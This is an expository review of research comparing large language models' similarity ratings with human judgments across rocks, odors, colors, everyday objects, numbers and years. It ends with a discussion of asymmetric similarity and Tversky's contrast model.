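A property can be missing from a map but still present in the judgments. GPT-4o's ratings of rocks reflected hue, meaning whether a rock is reddish or greenish, but the eight-dimensional map largely missed it. The correlation for hue was 0.32 with eight dimensions and 0.80 with ten. Some increase is inevitable, because extra dimensions give the alignment more to work with, but the effect is small with this many items. Even ten columns of random numbers, combined in the best possible way, would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.17 with a human dimension. The smaller map probably missed hue because hue affected the ratings less than other properties did, and a program limited to eight dimensions drops whatever contributes least to the fit.

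Changing how GPT-4o used the rating scale had little effect on its map. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave lower ratings than people did. A second prompt told it to use the full scale and to choose a 4 or 5 when unsure. This spread the ratings out more, but they still correlated 0.92 with the first set, and the two maps were nearly identical because nonmetric scaling discarded most of the difference. Both prompts asked for visual similarity, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if a prompt asked a different question.

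Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, used the same photographs but more directly asked models to rate each rock on one named property at a time. GPT-4o agreed well with people on lightness, shininess, strength of color and grain, and less well on more abstract properties such as organization. The similarity prompts named none of these properties, but similar dimensions emerged from the answers to those prompts.

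### Predicting how people classify rocks

A good map should also predict things people do outside the rating task. Sanders and colleagues tested this with the exemplar model of categorization, in a version that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It assumes that people classify a new object by comparing it with examples they remember from each category. The similarity between the new object $i$ and a remembered example $j$ shrinks as the distance $d_{ij}$ between them on the map grows:

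$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

Let $S_J$ be the new object's total similarity to all the remembered examples of category $J$. With $M$ categories, the probability that a person chooses $J$ is then

$$P(J) = \frac{\varepsilon}{M} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{S_J^{\gamma}}{S_1^{\gamma}+\dots+S_M^{\gamma}}$$

Here $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, $\gamma$ sets how consistently people choose the category with the greatest total similarity, and $\varepsilon$ is how often they guess.

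Suppose someone remembers two examples of granite, at distances 1 and 2 from a new rock, and two of basalt, at distances 2 and 3. With $c = 1$, the similarities add up to 0.50 for granite and 0.19 for basalt. If the person never guesses, they call the new rock granite 73% of the time when $\gamma = 1$ and 88% of the time when $\gamma = 2$.

The classification data came from an experiment in which people learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten types. The exemplar model used the rocks' positions on a map and three adjustable parameters to predict how often people assigned each rock to each type, a total of 1,200 proportions. A larger version added five properties that help distinguish rock types, such as the presence of small fragments in a fine-grained rock, and let each dimension have its own weight.

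| Source of the map | Variance explained, map only | Variance explained, larger version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (second prompt) | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Human ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's map predicted human classification better than the map made from human similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a "denoised" version of human perception. Most of the 64,620 pairs received only one or two human ratings, so a single tired or unusual rater could determine a pair's score. GPT-4o's scores were averages over its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and contained much less random variation.

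A consistent judge can predict people better than they predict one another. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) measures human agreement on odd-one-out tasks by the probability that two randomly chosen answers are the same. If 60% of people choose one item, 30% another and 10% the third, this probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A model that always picks the most popular item would agree with a random person 60% of the time.

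Noise may not be the whole explanation, though. Each rock's position on the human map depends on 359 pairs, so many of the errors in single ratings should cancel out. GPT-4o may also have recognized some of the rocks. If it rated two pieces of granite as more alike because it recognized both as granite, its map would pull the members of each type together. The map would then seem to fit people who had just learned those types, even if untrained people would not see the similarity. GPT-4o's lead shrinks from 6 percentage points to less than 1 when the exemplar model gets extra geological properties, which fits this explanation, although better weights for the dimensions could also account for it. Collecting more human ratings of the same pairs would help to decide, because the human map should catch up with GPT-4o's if noise is the problem.

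Averaged over the eight dimensions, Qwen's map aligned with the human map slightly better than GPT-4o's did (0.76 against 0.75), but it predicted classification much worse. The alignment could stretch each dimension separately, so a map with the right dimensions could score well even if their relative importance was wrong. The simple exemplar model uses the map's distances without this adjustment. In the larger version of the model, which can reweight the dimensions, Qwen nearly caught up with GPT-4o.

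### Maps of smell

Smell is harder because there is no simple way to tell from a molecule's structure how it smells. The usual human data are Andrew Dravnieks's 1985 odor profiles, for which more than 100 panel members rated odorants on 146 descriptors. In *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, the names of 160 of these odorants. The model rated the similarity of all 12,720 pairs from 0 to 1.

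On the resulting two-dimensional map, chemicals of the same kind, such as alcohols, lie close together, as they do on a map of the panel's data. A second map, of 75 essential oils, has floral (rose, jasmine, ylang-ylang), citrus and woody clusters. But the model's ratings correlated only 0.33 with the distances between the panel's profiles, so they shared about 11% of their variance. The model's map and the panel's map look more alike than this because a reader notices a few highlighted groups, while the correlation covers every pair.

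The result also depends on how the researchers compute the human distances. Unlike Ekman's raters, Dravnieks's panel never judged similarity directly, so there is no single human matrix to compare with. The correlation of 0.33 uses cosine distance, which compares the patterns of two profiles and ignores their overall strength. With Euclidean distance, Harada and colleagues found no meaningful relation between any of their models and the panel.

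Harada and colleagues also plotted stress against the number of dimensions. For GPT-4o-mini and the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, stress kept falling even at high numbers of dimensions, which they took as a sign of strong reasoning. But stress normally falls as dimensions are added, whatever the quality of the answers. In metric scaling, which they used, stress levels off above zero if the ratings can't be distances. A curve that keeps falling may therefore mean only that the ratings behave more like distances, which they could do without resembling human judgments. The larger models' ratings also correlated more strongly with the panel's data, which is better evidence that these models did better.

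*Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions* (November 2026), from the same group, uses 160 descriptions instead of 12,720 ratings. GPT-4o-mini described how each substance smells, and a second program converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and computed the distances between them. The descriptions are often right, for example that isoamyl acetate smells of banana and isovaleric acid of cheese and sweaty socks. The distances correlated 0.30 with the panel's data at first and 0.35 after the researchers optimized the prompts, about the same as direct ratings. The method has the advantages that a reader can see why two odors are close and that adding an odor doesn't move the others, whereas MDS positions depend on the whole set. Adding dimensions again lowered stress, in places below the level for the human data, but lower stress doesn't mean a closer match to the human data.

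Larger and newer models also have trouble with smell. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, models rated how similar two mixtures of 2 to 10 molecules smell, on a four-level scale from "strongly similar" to "strongly dissimilar". The best configuration was right 35% of the time, and the best correlations with human ratings were only about 0.35. Noise in human judgments can't explain most of this shortfall, because a specialized program had reached 0.78 on human similarity data for mixtures.

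The researchers found that the models took a shortcut, judging how similar two mixtures smell by how many molecules they share. Accuracy on similar-smelling mixtures was about 85% when they shared many molecules and close to zero when they shared few. A map of such ratings would mostly show which mixtures share ingredients.

Makri and colleagues found that, across all tasks, the models scored about 7 percentage points higher when given the common names of molecules instead of a notation for their structure. They conclude that the models rely mainly on associations with the names. That would also help explain the results for essential oils, since "lemon" and "grapefruit" appear together in many texts that have nothing to do with smell.

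### Newer models on related tasks

Other studies from 2026 suggest that models agree with people more on broad categories than on fine distinctions. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), vision-language models, which process both images and text, had to choose the color that goes with a word. The more successful ones agreed with people on words such as "banana" and "pumpkin", but almost every family of models picked the precise shades people choose less often than people did. Some models made much larger errors, such as choosing green for wheat or the same blue for apples, axolotls and toads.

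*AppCon-Bench* (2026) tested models' judgments of how materials look. Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers agreed best with people's on most of the tasks, labeled two materials the same more often than people did, even when it also labeled them as different in both glossiness and metallic look. Its answers to one question therefore don't reliably predict its answers to another, and a map built from its similarity ratings might not show which materials it would label the same.

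### Is text about perception enough?

Marjieh and colleagues had expected that GPT-4 might do better on color than its predecessors because its training included images. It did improve on the average of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by 0.15, but it improved about as much on pitch, taste and consonants, for which pictures should be of little use. When they showed it patches of color instead of codes, the correlation with human ratings was 0.77, no better than with color names. (The comparison slightly disadvantages the images, since those prompts contained no examples and GPT-4 answered only once per pair.)

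In another test, 17 people described what each of Ekman's colors brought to mind, and GPT-4 rated the colors from these descriptions alone. The correlation was still 0.53. Such descriptions therefore contain some of the information about which colors look alike, and a model trained on enough of them could learn it.

The language of the prompt also affects how GPT-4 names colors. Russian has separate everyday words for dark and light blue. When GPT-4 named colors from the same 330 hex codes in English and Russian, it used both Russian words and divided the blues differently than in English. The two languages may divide the same color map in different places, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 judges the similarity of blues differently in Russian.

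These findings support the claim that a model trained mostly on human writing can give similarity judgments that match the structure of human perception. They don't show that the model perceives anything or that it stores a color wheel. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) looks for perceptual structure inside the networks.

Text also seems to be a better source for some domains than others. Makri and colleagues cite a comparison of about 4,400 words in which models agreed with people most about properties unrelated to the senses or movement, less about sensory properties, and least about how people use their bodies to interact with things. Training on images improved agreement about sensory properties but not about movement.

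## What do the maps show for objects, numbers and years?

Researchers can check a map of colors against decades of human data, a map of years against the calendar, and a map of countries against surveys. They have no comparable measure of how similar two everyday objects are, such as an almond and a satellite, so they usually compare the model's map with the similarity judgments of large numbers of people. A model that departs from those judgments has not necessarily made a mistake.

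### Everyday objects

Du and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision the same odd-one-out questions that 12,340 people had answered about photographs of the objects. They derived 66 dimensions from each set of answers and interpreted each dimension by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it. If these are all animals, for example, the dimension is "animal-related".

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
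|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that one label explains clearly (of 66) | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| New choices predicted correctly (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right category (chance is about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The dimensions reach 95% of the highest possible accuracy for people but only 86–87% for the models, so they miss more of what the models did consistently.

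For the fourth row, a program assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories, such as food or vehicles, had the nearest average position. GPT-3.5 did better than Gemini, even though only Gemini's prompts included photographs. This may be because GPT-3.5's prompts included a definition of each object from a dictionary database, Google or Wikipedia, and definitions usually begin by naming the category.

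GPT-3.5's choices did not produce the human dimensions for white, red, black, tubular, spherical or grid-like objects. Gemini's choices produced some dimensions for shape and texture, but none for particular colors. The models' dimensions divide categories more finely than the human ones. For example, GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for vegetables and fruits, for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks, while people mostly had broader ones for food and animals. 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension.

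A dimension can be missing from a map even if the model has the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 arranged colors in a circle when asked about colors. In Du and colleagues' task, GPT-3.5 had little information about color because definitions seldom mention it. Gemini could see the colors but apparently gave them little weight when it compared objects.

### What makes a model's choices humanlike

Both of those models are now several generations old. Studdiford and colleagues ran a similar task with 77 open models on 128 of the same objects to find which features of a model predict a close match with the human map. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models also matched people better (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters), but the width of a model's layers predicted the match better than its total size.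 The main results held when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions.

More capable models do not always match the human map more closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than GPT-3.5, matched it less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, an older program that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, came surprisingly close to people. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations taken from inside Llama 3 70B predicted human similarity ratings of word pairs better than FastText did, and also reflected the categories of objects more clearly. The two results do not contradict each other, because they use different human data and one concerns answers while the other concerns internal representations.

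Studdiford and colleagues also found that models matched people less well on words with several meanings. The method may explain this, because the models read only names while the people saw photographs. A photograph of a bat shows whether it is the animal or the sports equipment.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings of digits

The digits 911 can stand for a quantity or for a phone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They asked each model about every pair in both orders, which took about a million questions per model.

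The researchers tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One depends on value:

$$d_{\log}(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|} = 1 - \frac{\text{smaller number}}{\text{larger number}}$$

(They added a tiny constant to each number so that the formula also works for zero.) By this measure, 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart, but 510 and 520 are only 0.02 apart. The measure reflects the finding that people distinguish large numbers less sharply than small ones. The other measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of digits to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The distance between 200 and 100 is 1, because only the first digit has to be replaced.

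The table shows how much of the variance in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the models. In two versions of the prompt, the researchers wrapped the numbers in "int()" or "str()", which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or a string of characters.

| Prompt | Value alone | Digits alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
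| Marked as strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The separate shares add up to more than the combined share because numbers close in value often have digits in common. For plain numbers, using digits as well as value to predict the ratings raised the explained variance from 61% to 73%, so the models did not rate by value alone. Marking the numbers as integers reduced the influence of the digits but did not remove it. Writing the numbers in base 4 increased it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the digits alone explained 11% of the variance in ordinary notation and 37% in base 4.

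Four numbers illustrate how the two influences combine in a map. The numbers 199 and 200 are close in value but share no digits, while 200 and 300 differ by 100 but in only one digit. The table shows each kind of distance divided by its largest value, and the last row gives the average of the two.

| | 299–300 | 199–200 | 200–300 | 199–299 | 200–299 | 199–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By value | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
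| By digits | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1 |

Nonmetric scaling can fit the averages perfectly with a rectangle. Its short sides connect 199 with 200 and 299 with 300, and its long sides connect 199 with 299 and 200 with 300. One axis separates the numbers by value, and the other separates those ending in 99 from those ending in 00. If the digits counted twice as much as the value, the sides connecting numbers with similar digits would be the short ones. On a line, the only perfect fit is a degenerate one that puts 199 and 200 at one point and 299 and 300 at another.

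A researcher who saw only the rectangle might conclude that the model is confused about which numbers are close. Marjieh and colleagues tested this by telling the models that an experimenter needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has test tubes with 685 and 791, then asking which is more similar to the required dose. A model that compares the numbers digit by digit will choose 685, even though 791 is closer in value.

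Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of the three-digit problems, Llama 70B in 11%, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, GPT-4o was wrong in 0.4% of problems. Yet digits explained 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's similarity ratings, compared with 11% for Llama 70B. GPT-4o's ratings probably reflected how the numbers look because the question about similarity was open, while its choices of tube did not because the task called for a quantity. The Llama models' wrong choices suggest a real difficulty in separating how a number looks from its quantity.

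### Years

Years are also numbers, but they lie on a calendar with equal steps. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, had 12 models rate the similarity of all pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. They suspected that the models would compare years from the standpoint of the present, much as a person finds last year and the year before quite distinct but can hardly tell 1621 from 1622. Their formula for this is

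$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \big|\,\ln|R-i| \mp \ln|R-j|\,\big|$$

where $R$ is the reference year. The sign is minus when both years are on the same side of $R$ and plus when they are on opposite sides. With $R$ at 2025, the distance between 2015 and 2020 is $\ln 10 - \ln 5$, or 0.69. Between 1920 and 1925 it is only 0.05, although both pairs are five years apart.

They compared this formula with the two simpler measures from the study of numbers. One is the difference between the logarithms of the years, which is nearly the same as calendar distance over this range. The other is the number of digits that must change to turn one year into the other. *The Other Mind* (2025), an extended version, reports the share of variance that each explains. The last column below gives a separate estimate of the reference year, the point where the model rated neighboring years as least alike.

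| Model | Logarithm of the year | Digits | Distance from 2025 | Estimated reference year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 40% | 54% | 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 37% | 45% | 2011 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 44% | 58% | 2010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 42% | 58% | none clear |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 30% | 31% | 2020 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40% | 43% | 43% | none clear |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 47% | 63% | 2012 |
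| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 44% | 42% | none clear |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23% | 16% | 22% | none clear |

No formula explains more than 4% for the three remaining models, Qwen2.5 3B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. The formula with a reference year fits best for six of the 12 models, including Qwen2.5 3B, where the fit is negligible. Its lead is clear for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B. Li and colleagues say the pattern emerges in larger models. The smallest models lack it, but among the Qwen models it is strongest at 14 billion parameters and weaker at 32 and 72 billion.

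Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 in advance because letting the program search for the best year gave results they could not interpret. The separate estimates, which range from 2010 to 2024, support a reference point in the recent past, but only for five models.

The first digit of the year changes from 1 to 2 in 2000, close to the proposed reference point. A model that simply rated years with different first digits as less alike would also produce a break there, and the formula could pick it up. When Li and colleagues called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the plain logarithm fitted best for nine of the 12 models, which suggests that the word "year" affects the ratings. GPT-4o is an exception, since the distance from 2025 explained 65% of its ratings of plain numbers, slightly more than the logarithm did. It may have recognized the numbers as possible years,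 or the formula may partly measure differences in digits.

The formula also gives odd results near the reference year. For example, it puts 2015 further from 2035 than from 1525. It is therefore better evidence for the general pattern, in which distant years crowd together, than for exact distances.

Models also rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years. Li and colleagues found a possible source using embedding models, which convert each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. When they applied MDS to the lists for the 1,000 years, the distant past and the future each formed dense clusters. People write a lot about recent years and very little about 2400, so a model trained on text has little information to distinguish 2400 from 2401.

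This is the clearest case of a map that departs systematically from the calendar, but it isn't evidence that the models get dates wrong, because the prompt asked how similar two years are, not how many years lie between them. Most people could name many more changes between 2019 and 2020 than between 1619 and 1620, so even a historian who can calculate the intervals correctly might give ratings like the models'. The study doesn't show whether people in general would, because Li and colleagues compared the models with formulas, not with human ratings of the same years.

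### One model, three tasks

A map is more useful if it also describes how the model behaves in other tasks. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They made one human map from features that Belgian students had listed in Dutch, a second from triplet choices by 18 Americans, and a third from pair ratings by ten Americans. Despite the different languages and tasks, the maps agreed closely. After Procrustes alignment, the feature map shared 96% of its variance with the triplet map and 84% with the rating map, and the triplet and rating maps shared 72%.

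The researchers then gave the same tasks to GPT-3. For the feature task, they had it describe each item, which produced 580 different features, and then asked whether each item has each feature ("Are alligators ectothermic?"). The table shows how much variance GPT-3's maps shared with the human ones.

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
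| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's feature and triplet maps shared 72% with each other, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. Its rating map shared less than half with either one. Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual core and may organize its concepts differently for each task.

However, most of the inconsistency comes from one task, and GPT-3 may have been bad at rating similarity on a seven-point scale. Later models are much better at this. For example, GPT-4o's similarity ratings of rocks produced a map that predicted how people classify them. Even so, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites the GPT-3 result as a general difference between people and language models. Running all three tasks on a current model would show whether that difference remains.

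High agreement between these maps is also weak evidence that they share finer distinctions. Every good map of the 30 items separates tools from reptiles, and this division alone accounts for much of the shared variance. Within the two groups, GPT-3's triplet map looked very different from its feature map, which had recognizable clusters for snakes, crocodiles and turtles. But the human triplet map also showed few subgroups, so their absence may be partly due to the triplet task.

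### Senses and movement

Agreement with people also depends on which properties are rated. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 properties, and compared the results with existing human ratings. Seven properties were general, such as how pleasant or concrete something is. Six concerned how much people experience it through each sense, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five concerned how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso.

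On all seven general properties, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of action, GPT-4's ratings were about as close to an individual person's as two people's ratings are to each other. The other three models reached this level in 9 of 21 comparisons for general properties and in none for senses or actions.

Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare how the words are arranged. They treated each word's ratings within a group of properties as coordinates, then compared the distances between words for each model with those for individual people. For all four models, the correlations with people were lower for actions than for general properties, but the size of the gap for the senses depended on the model. For the two OpenAI models, the correlations were about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general properties, and 0.21 lower for actions. For the two Google models, they were more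 than 0.2 lower for both.

Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4, which had trained on images, improved most over GPT-3.5 on properties related to vision. The strength of a property's relation to vision explained 70% of the differences in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Studdiford and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on images made no difference by itself to how well models matched people. Once they accounted for other features, models trained on images matched people slightly less well.

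The tasks can explain part of this disagreement. A model may learn from images how much of our experience of a flower is visual without changing whether it judges a flower to be more like a tree or a vase. Both comparisons also have weaknesses, since GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and only a few of Studdiford and colleagues' 77 models had trained on images.

### Figurative language

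How well a model seems to match people can depend on the measure used, even when the measures are computed from the same answers. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and four models rate 240 short sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or concerning. The sentences included plain statements, idioms, jokes, emotional and sarcastic remarks, and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). Half were sensible, and half had been altered so that they lost their point.

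The first measure averages the ratings of all sentences of one kind and correlates the 40 averages with the human averages. The second is RSA, which here computes the distance between two sentences from their 40 ratings.

| | Correlation of average ratings | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 |

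Bollepally and colleagues interpret the lower correlations for distances as a sign that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations. But both columns come from the same ratings, so neither measures anything further inside the model. Averaging also hides errors. If a model swaps its ratings of two sarcastic sentences, the average for sarcasm stays the same, but the distances from both sentences to the others change. We should therefore expect some of the gap from the measures alone. The models do still differ from people, because the distances from two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.75 or more, higher than for any of the models. Llama's distances matched better than its averages, but this reversed when the researchers reworded the prompt, with correlations of 0.30 for the averages and 0.19 for the distances.

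Newer models did not always match people better. For emotional sentences, the correlation between the models' distances and people's fell from 0.70 with Gemma 2 to 0.31 with Gemma 4. For slang, it rose from 0.43 with Gemma 3 to 0.69 with Gemma 4. The three models differ in generation as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size, which the researchers conclude is small.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

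A model can answer each item consistently without judging what the researcher intended it to judge. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) shows this with a game in which the right answers can be calculated. The model is shown a pair of objects that is hidden from a listener, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and has to help the listener pick it out from 100 possible pairs. It can send only one clue from a fixed list, such as "about the size of a football". That clue describes this pair best, but "about the size of a chicken egg" helps the listener more because it fits fewer of the other pairs.

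Huynh tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters and scored their answers in three ways, which gave 21 results. In all 21, the model's choice depended on the objects in the question. But in eight of them, the clues were not detectably more helpful to the listener than random clues, in a test of 125 items. On a scale where random clues score 0.46, the best descriptions 0.69 and the most helpful clues 1, the models scored between 0.46 and 0.67. How strongly a model responded to the objects correlated only weakly (0.30) with how far it was from random.

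These models were small, and larger ones may not score as poorly. But the problem for similarity studies doesn't depend on model size. A model that always picked the object with the longest name as the odd one out would give stable answers and predictable held-out choices, and its map would show word length. Du and colleagues found that 66 dimensions predict most of a model's new choices, which is evidence that the choices are consistent in this sense. The evidence that the choices reflect knowledge about the objects comes from comparisons with something outside the model, such as the 18 categories and the human dimensions.

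## What happens when A is more like B than B is like A?

A distance has the same value in both directions. On any map, North Korea is exactly as far from China as China is from North Korea. This property, symmetry, is one of the metric axioms, the rules that every distance obeys. Judges don't have to obey it. Someone can answer "How similar is North Korea to China?" with one number and "How similar is China to North Korea?" with another. No configuration of points can then reproduce both answers, and adding dimensions doesn't help. (Guttman's theorem guarantees a perfect fit only when each pair has a single value.)

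### Countries in both directions

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's similarity judgments can be asymmetric. He also questioned the triangle inequality, but his evidence against symmetry was more direct. He observed that statements about similarity have a preferred order. For example, people say that an ellipse is like a circle, not that a circle is like an ellipse. The item being described is the subject, and the other is the referent, which is usually the better known or more typical of the two.

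Tversky and Itamar Gati tested Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries, each with a more prominent country and a less prominent one. When 69 students chose between two sentences, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. For every other pair, most students also preferred the sentence that likened the less prominent country to the more prominent one.

Tversky and Gati (1978) also collected similarity ratings in *Studies of Similarity*, because preferring a sentence is not the same as judging similarity. Two groups of 77 students rated the pairs from 1 (no similarity) to 20, and the two groups rated each pair in opposite directions. The average rating was 14.2 for North Korea's similarity to China and 13.1 for China's similarity to North Korea. Over all 21 pairs, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the prominent country was the referent.

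This difference was statistically significant but small. For each student, the researchers subtracted the average rating of pairs with a prominent subject from the average rating of pairs with a prominent referent. The mean of these scores was 0.42, about a quarter of their standard deviation. For some pairs, the difference was reversed. For example, the students rated Japan as more similar to the Philippines (12.4) than the Philippines to Japan (11.9), although they considered Japan more prominent.

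Another 46 students rated how different the countries are, and the asymmetry reversed. They judged the prominent country to differ more from the other one than the other way round, by 0.63 points on average. This counts against the explanation that people give higher numbers to sentences that sound natural, because the natural order received higher ratings for similarity but lower ratings for difference.

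Even a small asymmetry can distort a nonmetric map. Nonmetric scaling permits equal distances, so a gap between the two ratings of one pair causes no misfit by itself. But North Korea and China are rated 13.1 in one direction and 14.2 in the other, and a single distance has to represent both. The ratings for England's similarity to Ireland (13.3) and India's to Ceylon (13.9) fall between those two, so preserving the ranking requires placing all three pairs equally far apart, which erases every distinction within the gap.

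Tversky also found asymmetries without using rating scales. In one experiment, people saw two block letters in quick succession, one of which they knew in advance, and said whether the two were the same. They wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the known letter contained the other, as E contains F, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained the known one. In his reanalysis of the 1957 Morse code experiment, 336 of the 555 pairs of signals with different lengths drew more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, and 181 drew more when the longer one did. The map of the Morse signals can't show this asymmetry because it has only one distance for each pair.

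### How reliable the human effect is

In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend the finding but couldn't reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 American students rated pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale. In the condition closest to the original study, the average rating for countries was 5.48 with the prominent country as the referent and 5.39 with it as the subject. For animals, it was 4.88 in both directions. A second experiment used 30 more varied pairs, such as "zebra" and "skunk", and 261 students. The averages for the two directions differed by less than a tenth of a point.

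In both experiments, each person saw a pair in only one direction. An asymmetry appeared when Aguilar and Medin had people rate both directions, one immediately after the other. For 12 pairs on which earlier participants had agreed about prominence, the average rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject. The researchers also repeated a 1996 study by another group that had found asymmetric ratings of countries. They used the same materials and procedure, but the difference was again less than a tenth of a point.

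*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a much larger project, repeated 28 psychology findings, typically with thousands of participants, including one from Tversky and Gati's chapter. The overall effect for that finding was near zero and in the opposite direction to the original, as quoted in *Studies of Similarity*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

Asymmetry in human similarity ratings is small at best and appears only under some conditions. People's preference for one sentence over its reverse can be much stronger, but it may have a different cause. Bowdle and Gentner (1997), in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, argue that people prefer the more informative direction. A listener who hears "Saddam Hussein is similar to Adolf Hitler" can apply well-known facts about Hitler to Hussein, but would learn little about Hitler from the reverse. In one of their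 experiments, 48 students read pairs of similar stories, one of which was less coherent, for instance because it lacked an important causal link. As Bowdle and Gentner predicted, the students preferred to compare the less coherent story to the coherent one.

This explanation works even if similarity itself is symmetric. A language model that prefers "North Korea is similar to China" to the reverse may likewise have learned only how people phrase comparisons. A researcher has to collect ratings in both directions to find out whether the model's similarity judgments are asymmetric.

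### The contrast model

Tversky explained asymmetry without using a space at all. In his contrast model, each item is a set of features. Similarity increases with the features two items share and decreases with the features that only one of them has:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A\cap B$ contains the features that $a$ and $b$ share, $A-B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Tversky assumed that people pay more attention to the subject of a comparison, so the subject's distinctive features count for more ($\alpha > \beta$).

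Suppose that all features are equally salient, so that $f$ simply counts them. North Korea and China share three features, North Korea has one of its own, and China has five. With weights of $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the two similarities are

$$S(\text{North Korea},\text{China}) = 3 - 0.8\times 1 - 0.2\times 5 = 1.2$$

$$S(\text{China},\text{North Korea}) = 3 - 0.8\times 5 - 0.2\times 1 = -1.2$$

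The negative value has no special meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. China is less similar to North Korea than North Korea is to China because China's five distinctive features carry the larger weight when China is the subject.

The model also predicts no asymmetry when someone asks how similar the two countries are to each other, because neither is the subject and the weights should therefore be equal. With both weights at 0.5, the similarity is 0 in either order. Asymmetry should also disappear when the two items' distinctive features are equally salient.

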